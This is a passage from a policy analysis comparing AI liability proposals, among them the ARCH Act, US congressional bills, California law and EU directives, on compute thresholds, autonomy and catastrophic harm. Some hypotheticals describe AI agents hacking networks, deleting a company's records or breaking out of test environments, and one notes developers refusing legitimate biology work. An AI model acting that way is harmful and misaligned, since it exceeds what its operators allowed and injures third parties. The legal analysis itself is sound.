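The breadth test is easy to meet. The domains include language, reasoning, analysis and planning, so a program that analyses a chess position and plans a reply arguably works in two of them. Developers of narrow systems would therefore rely on the exclusion for single tasks, which is stricter than Aguirre's condition because it requires a model to be "designed and deployed exclusively" for one well-defined task in a constrained environment. A self-driving car has one task, but public roads are not obviously a constrained environment. The clause also has a drafting error, because it excludes single-task models from the category "high-capability AI model", which the bill never defines,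 while the liability rule applies to a "frontier AI model". A court would probably read the two terms as the same, but a legislature should correct the wording first.

Aguirre compares a system's ability with that of human experts, whereas the ARCH Act's test is whether a model could cause a catastrophe. After a catastrophe, the model involved will almost always meet that test, because a model that has caused 100 deaths was able to cause them. The test may help a developer determine before release whether the law covers a product, but it will rarely defeat a claim. In practice the bill has no exemption for weakness, so it would also cover a mediocre system that did great damage because thousands of copies were running.

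The ARCH Act does not exempt passive systems. Suppose a chatbot that can't act by itself gives a terrorist the missing steps for a biological weapon, and 300 people die. If the chatbot counted as passive, the families would have to prove carelessness under Aguirre's scheme, but under the ARCH Act they would have to prove only that the model caused the deaths. The bill doesn't require autonomy, which is one of Aguirre's three conditions for strict liability, and a developer can't defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own or contrary to its design. However, removing the exemption extends strict liability to misuse by criminals. Ramakrishnan's objection is strongest here, since a developer might respond by refusing to help with legitimate biology.

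The lack of an exemption for guaranteed safety makes little difference to a developer whose system is as safe as its proof suggests. Such a developer would seldom owe damages, so its main burdens under strict liability would be insurance and the risk that the proof's assumptions are wrong. Without this exemption, nobody has to decide in advance whether a proof is good enough. The ARCH Act needs no agency, auditor or safety case, because courts would apply all its tests after the harm occurs.

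### Who is in the chain

The ARCH Act would exempt companies that host, resell or build on a frontier model, along with universities and end users, unless they belong to the same group as its developer. It would also void contracts that make customers cover a frontier developer's losses. The Institute argues that these customers have little ability to test or fix the models they buy. That is true of a small software firm, but less so of a large cloud company that could monitor how its customers use a model. Aguirre's scheme would hold the cloud company liable too.

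Under the ARCH Act, all the frontier developers that contributed to a model are jointly and severally liable. If a "student" model was trained on the output of a "teacher" model, the teacher's developer counts as a contributor. Aguirre's rule instead adds the teacher's compute to the student's total, which can make the student's developer strictly liable. Suppose Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on an American model's answers and has never done a training run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The ARCH Act would exempt Moonshot, and the victims could try to sue the American company instead. But if Moonshot had used the answers without permission, a court might well decide that the American company's contribution was too remote. The victims would then have no strict-liability claim against anyone.

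A developer that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that any copy or derivative causes within five years of release. The time limit gives developers some certainty, but the copies will still exist after five years, and better scaffolding could make them more dangerous by then.

### Whose compute counts

The bill and its summary put the compute line in different places. The bill defines a frontier developer as one that has made a training run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and controls a frontier model, but its definition of a frontier model has no compute line. According to the Future of Life Institute's short summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the bill covers only models that were themselves trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

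Suppose company A has trained one model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and nine with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> each, while company B has trained ten with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> each. All 20 models are general and able to cause a catastrophe.

| Models | Covered by the bill's wording | Covered by the summary's version |
|---|---|---|
| A's large model | Yes | Yes |
| A's nine small models | Yes | No |
| B's ten small models | No | No |

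Under the bill's wording, people harmed by one of A's small models can sue under strict liability, while people harmed in the same way by an identical model from B have to prove fault. This makes some sense, because A may well have trained its small models on the large one's output, and the company that could afford the larger run is also more likely to be able to pay damages. Under the summary's version, A could keep its largest model in-house and sell nine capable models trained on its output without facing strict liability for them.

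The summary's version would exempt Anthropic's many 2026 Claude models trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but the bill's wording would cover those able to cause a catastrophe if at least one of the company's training runs had crossed that threshold.

But the bill's wording gives B a strong reason never to cross the line. If each of its ten models carried $5 million a year in expected catastrophic harm, B's first large run would add $50 million a year to its expected costs, before counting any risk from the new model. Even a failed run would add that much, because the definition doesn't require the run to have produced a usable model. The status also never expires. Crossing this line could cost far more than hiring a fiftieth worker costs a French firm.

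Kaplan thinks a company may be able to reach the frontier without any run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and neither version covers such a company. The Institute's other model bill of this kind avoids that problem by changing one word.

### A companion bill about defects

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat frontier models as products, so a victim would have to show that the model was defective. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has done a training run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP *or* controls a frontier model. Because the definition uses "or" instead of "and", it includes a company that controls a frontier model even if efficient training kept its compute below the threshold. This makes the threshold almost redundant.

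This bill's capability test depends on the harm a model could do "without meaningful human control". Like Aguirre's words about modest modification, the phrase means that a court would judge a chatbot as if somebody had already turned it into an agent. The threshold for harm is also much lower than in the ARCH Act. A single death or severe psychological harm is enough, so the test would probably include most general chatbots.

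This bill treats passivity and safety testing as evidence of whether the model was defective. A court would consider whether a person could really have prevented the harm, for example by approving each action or by watching the system and stopping it. A control that nobody could use under realistic conditions doesn't protect the developer, so a reviewer who approves 500 actions a day without reading them wouldn't help. The court would also look at the developer's security, tests and safeguards against misuse. If the developer fails to keep records of these for six years, the court may assume that the missing records would have counted against the developer.

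Treating safety measures as evidence is more forgiving than a safe harbour when measurements are uncertain, because a court can still count it in a developer's favour that a system is almost passive. But no score guarantees the milder liability rule, and compliance with regulations or industry practice does not by itself defeat a claim. A developer would learn only after a lawsuit whether its precautions had been good enough.

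### Counting the deaths

The ARCH Act applies strict liability only when a model causes one of four kinds of harm:

- the death of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

Deaths and injuries can come from a single event or from everything that one developer's models do over 12 months. If the chatbots of a company with 200 million users caused 100 separate suicides in a year, or one for every two million users, the families could all rely on strict liability, though they would still have to prove causation.

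The threshold leaves ordinary accidents under the usual liability rules. It also avoids a problem with Aguirre's wording, which would make a developer strictly liable for a bad investment tip. But it creates another sharp line. If 99 people die, every family has to prove carelessness or a defect, while a hundredth death would make strict liability apply to all of their claims. A company facing 102 claims would need to defeat only three of them on causation to escape strict liability for the other 99. A family that sues early can't know which rule will apply.

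The threshold also concentrates strict liability on the harms that developers are least able to pay for. If the property-damage test applies, a firm worth $10 billion bears the full cost only of disasters between $1 billion and $10 billion. Weil proposed punitive damages for near misses to fill this gap, but the bill leaves most near misses under existing law.

The bill sets no numerical threshold for infrastructure. A short attack on one regional water company might count as a significant disruption, so this is probably the easiest threshold to reach. It would also cover many of the attacks people most fear from autonomous agents.

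### Congress and the White House

The Trump administration agrees with Aguirre that liability can be useful before detailed regulation arrives, but it would keep the current liability rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, who used to lead the White House's AI policy, argue that existing law will work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Bessent told Congress that AI will be safest if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

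Under existing US law, a developer usually pays only if it was careless or its product was defective. The administration's position therefore gives every AI system the treatment that Aguirre would reserve for those in a safe harbour, even though its wording, taken literally, sounds like strict liability.

Existing law may also have gaps. Eastland reports that there are few precedents on how careful AI developers have to be, or on how to divide responsibility between a developer and the business that uses its model. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". But Roll Call reports that Paul Ohm, the law professor who urged senators to adopt strict liability, told them that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already support civil cases.

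Members of Congress have made several proposals that would change the rules. None of the five below is law.

| Proposal | Stage | Who would be liable | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the Senate, 2025 | Developers and deployers | Careless design, poor warnings, broken warranties, and unreasonably dangerous products |
| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Developers and deployers | Failing to prevent foreseeable harm |
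| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced October 2026 | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking by agents |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Developers of agents | Harm to third parties, even with reasonable care |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, still under discussion in December 2026 | Developers | Unintended actions against third parties |

The AI LEAD Act "applies products liability law to AI systems" in general, not only to powerful ones, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*. A claimant could show that the developer failed to take reasonable care over the design, or rely on one of the other grounds that PolicyRisk lists. The last of these, a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, doesn't depend on carelessness. Harm would include financial loss, damage to reputation and mental distress, so the same rule would apply to a weak chatbot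 and a powerful agent for almost any injury. The National Law Review adds that deployers could ask a court to dismiss a case against them if the developer is available and solvent. This would protect small businesses that deploy AI, and victims could still recover damages from the developer.

The Trump America AI Act would create a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Despite its name, the bill is a senator's draft, and it goes further than the administration, which prefers to rely on existing law.

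The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Hawley and Murphy, is narrower. It would amend the main federal hacking law, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking.

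This is close to a weakness condition for one dangerous skill, since the developer of an agent with no ability to hack would not be liable under the bill. The words "should have known" also weaken the incentive to avoid testing, because a developer that doesn't look for hacking ability can still be liable. But the bill is still a fault rule, so a company whose agents broke out of a well-designed test environment would owe nothing under it if a court found the safeguards reasonable. 葉 reports that Murphy wants responsible executives to face possible prison sentences. Aguirre would reserve criminal penalties for the worst cases.

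Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is the closest of the five to Aguirre's rule. Trahan released it as a discussion draft on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft concerns harm that agents do and would make it easier for third parties to sue.

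Suppose a company's AI agent deletes the company's own records and then breaks into a rival's network. As a third party, the rival could presumably use the CLAIM Act, while the company that chose the agent would have to rely on its contract or on existing law. In Aguirre's scheme, both could rely on strict liability. The CLAIM Act's distinction makes economic sense because a customer, unlike a bystander, can decide how much access to give an agent. A draft like this would also have to settle who counts as the developer when one company sells a chat-only model and a customer adds the scaffolding. Aguirre's conversion test would make the model's developer liable if the scaffolding was a modest change.

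The SAFE AI Act would also protect third parties by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026. The word "unintended" excludes attacks by criminals who deliberately use a model. That avoids the hardest dispute over strict liability, but the boundary could be hard to apply when a user gives an agent a vague order and the agent commits a crime to carry it out. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

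### A bill that does offer protection

Some American bills offer developers a safe harbour in the more common sense of immunity. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect a developer from civil suits when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional makes an error while using its product. The developer would have to publish technical documents about the model, and would lose the protection if it acted recklessly.

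The RISE Act's reasoning resembles the case for passive systems, since a trained person stands between the model and the person it might harm. But the fault rule would still apply to passive systems in Aguirre's scheme, so a patient could sue a careless developer, while under the RISE Act the patient might be able to sue only the doctor. The non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation has warned that federal and state bills with liability safe harbours may not deliver meaningful governance in return. A doctor could learn something about a model's limits from the documents the RISE Act requires, but publishing them is much easier than proving that a model can't act without a human.

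### State law and the risk of pre-emption

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm by itself. The law does not create strict liability, according to Humanoid Liability's *AI Legislation*. A developer can still argue that it took ordinary care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that its system didn't cause the injury. The ARCH Act contains a similar ban but combines it with strict liability, which also removes most of those other defences.

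If a state passed the ARCH Act, Congress could override it. In June 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The ARCH Act would declare development itself abnormally dangerous, so it could well have been among the laws affected. That risk has since fallen. Transformer reports that the three main proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI, including Trahan's, would leave stronger state laws in place.

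### Europe's retreat from strict liability

The European Parliament proposed a two-part scheme in October 2020, well before Aguirre did. In a resolution, it asked the European Commission for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable. Operators of all other AI systems would be liable unless they could prove they were not at fault. An annex would list the high-risk systems, which were those that operated autonomously and had a significant potential to cause harm, judged by their use, their degree of autonomy and the likely severity of the damage.

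The Parliament therefore made autonomy part of the test but did not directly use compute or breadth. A narrow system such as a drone could be on the list, while a general chatbot used for homework might not be. The resolution also proposed capping compensation for death or injury at €2 million. Compensation up to that amount would help individual victims of common accidents, but the cap would give developers little reason to prevent a catastrophe.

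In 2022, the Commission instead proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have kept fault-based liability for every AI system, whatever its risk (Fernandez 2023, *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*). To help victims, the directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company had broken a duty of care, a court could also have presumed that the breach led to the system's harmful output.

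Fernandez, writing for the Future of Life Institute, argued that this help was not enough for general-purpose systems. Even machine-learning experts struggle to explain why such a system produced a particular answer, so disclosure would often give victims documents that nobody could interpret. Judges would also have to decide how much care was reasonable when no accepted standards existed. Fernandez therefore recommended strict liability for general-purpose AI and, for other high-risk systems, a rule requiring the company to prove that it had been careful. That rule would protect victims more than the ordinary fault rule in Aguirre's safe harbours.

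That 2023 position drew the line by breadth and compute, with the compute threshold at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. It covered general-purpose systems "with and without humans in the loop", so passive systems were not exempt. It also counted the image generators Stable Diffusion and DALL-E as general-purpose, which Keep the Future Human does not. By 2026 the Institute suggested a threshold a thousand times higher. If algorithms became about six times more efficient each year between the two proposals, a model trained just below the 2026 threshold had roughly 100,000 times as much effective compute as one just below the 2023 threshold. The higher threshold fits a bill that covers only catastrophes, but people with smaller injuries must rely on other laws.

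The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. Europe's remaining shared law on liability here is the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A person who suffers injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage.

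When a technology is so complex that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, the directive lets a court presume one once the claimant has shown that it is likely. This helps victims of systems that nobody can explain, which was Fernandez's main concern about the other directive. But a company can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer might use that defence when a model behaves in a way that no existing test could have predicted, which is the kind of risk that strict liability for AI is meant to cover.

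Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a company attacked by somebody else's AI agent would have to rely on national law. Free software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt. Otherwise the directive covers AI products of every size and ability, including the weak and narrow systems that Aguirre would leave mostly to the fault rule. European law may therefore be more generous than Aguirre's proposal to a family injured by a defective self-driving car.

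### Which of the five conditions have been used

Legislators have found compute the easiest condition to write down. Besides the ARCH Act, California's SB 53 uses 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to define frontier models, and the EU's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup> to identify models with systemic risk. Both laws are in force, but they use compute to decide who must manage and disclose risks, not who compensates a victim. The liability proposals in Congress focus on what an AI system did and whom it hurt.

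The ARCH Act uses narrowness to exclude single-task systems, and Europe uses its opposite, generality, to apply special rules to general-purpose models. Weakness counts only as the lack of a specific dangerous ability, such as the ability to hack or to kill 100 people. No legislator has adopted Aguirre's comparison with human experts, which would be much harder to apply in court. Autonomy matters in the CLAIM Act, the Hawley–Murphy bill and the Parliament's resolution, but none of them uses the kind of conversion test a passive safe harbour would need. A guarantee of safety doesn't release a developer under any of these texts.

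Legislators have also used these conditions mainly as definitions, which changes who has to prove them. Under Aguirre's scheme, a developer that wants the compute safe harbour has to supply a credible estimate. Under the ARCH Act, a victim would normally have to prove that the developer had used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a training run, and developers usually keep that figure confidential. A court could order the company to produce its records, but a legislature could make that unnecessary by presuming that any developer of a capable general model has exceeded the threshold unless it proves otherwise.
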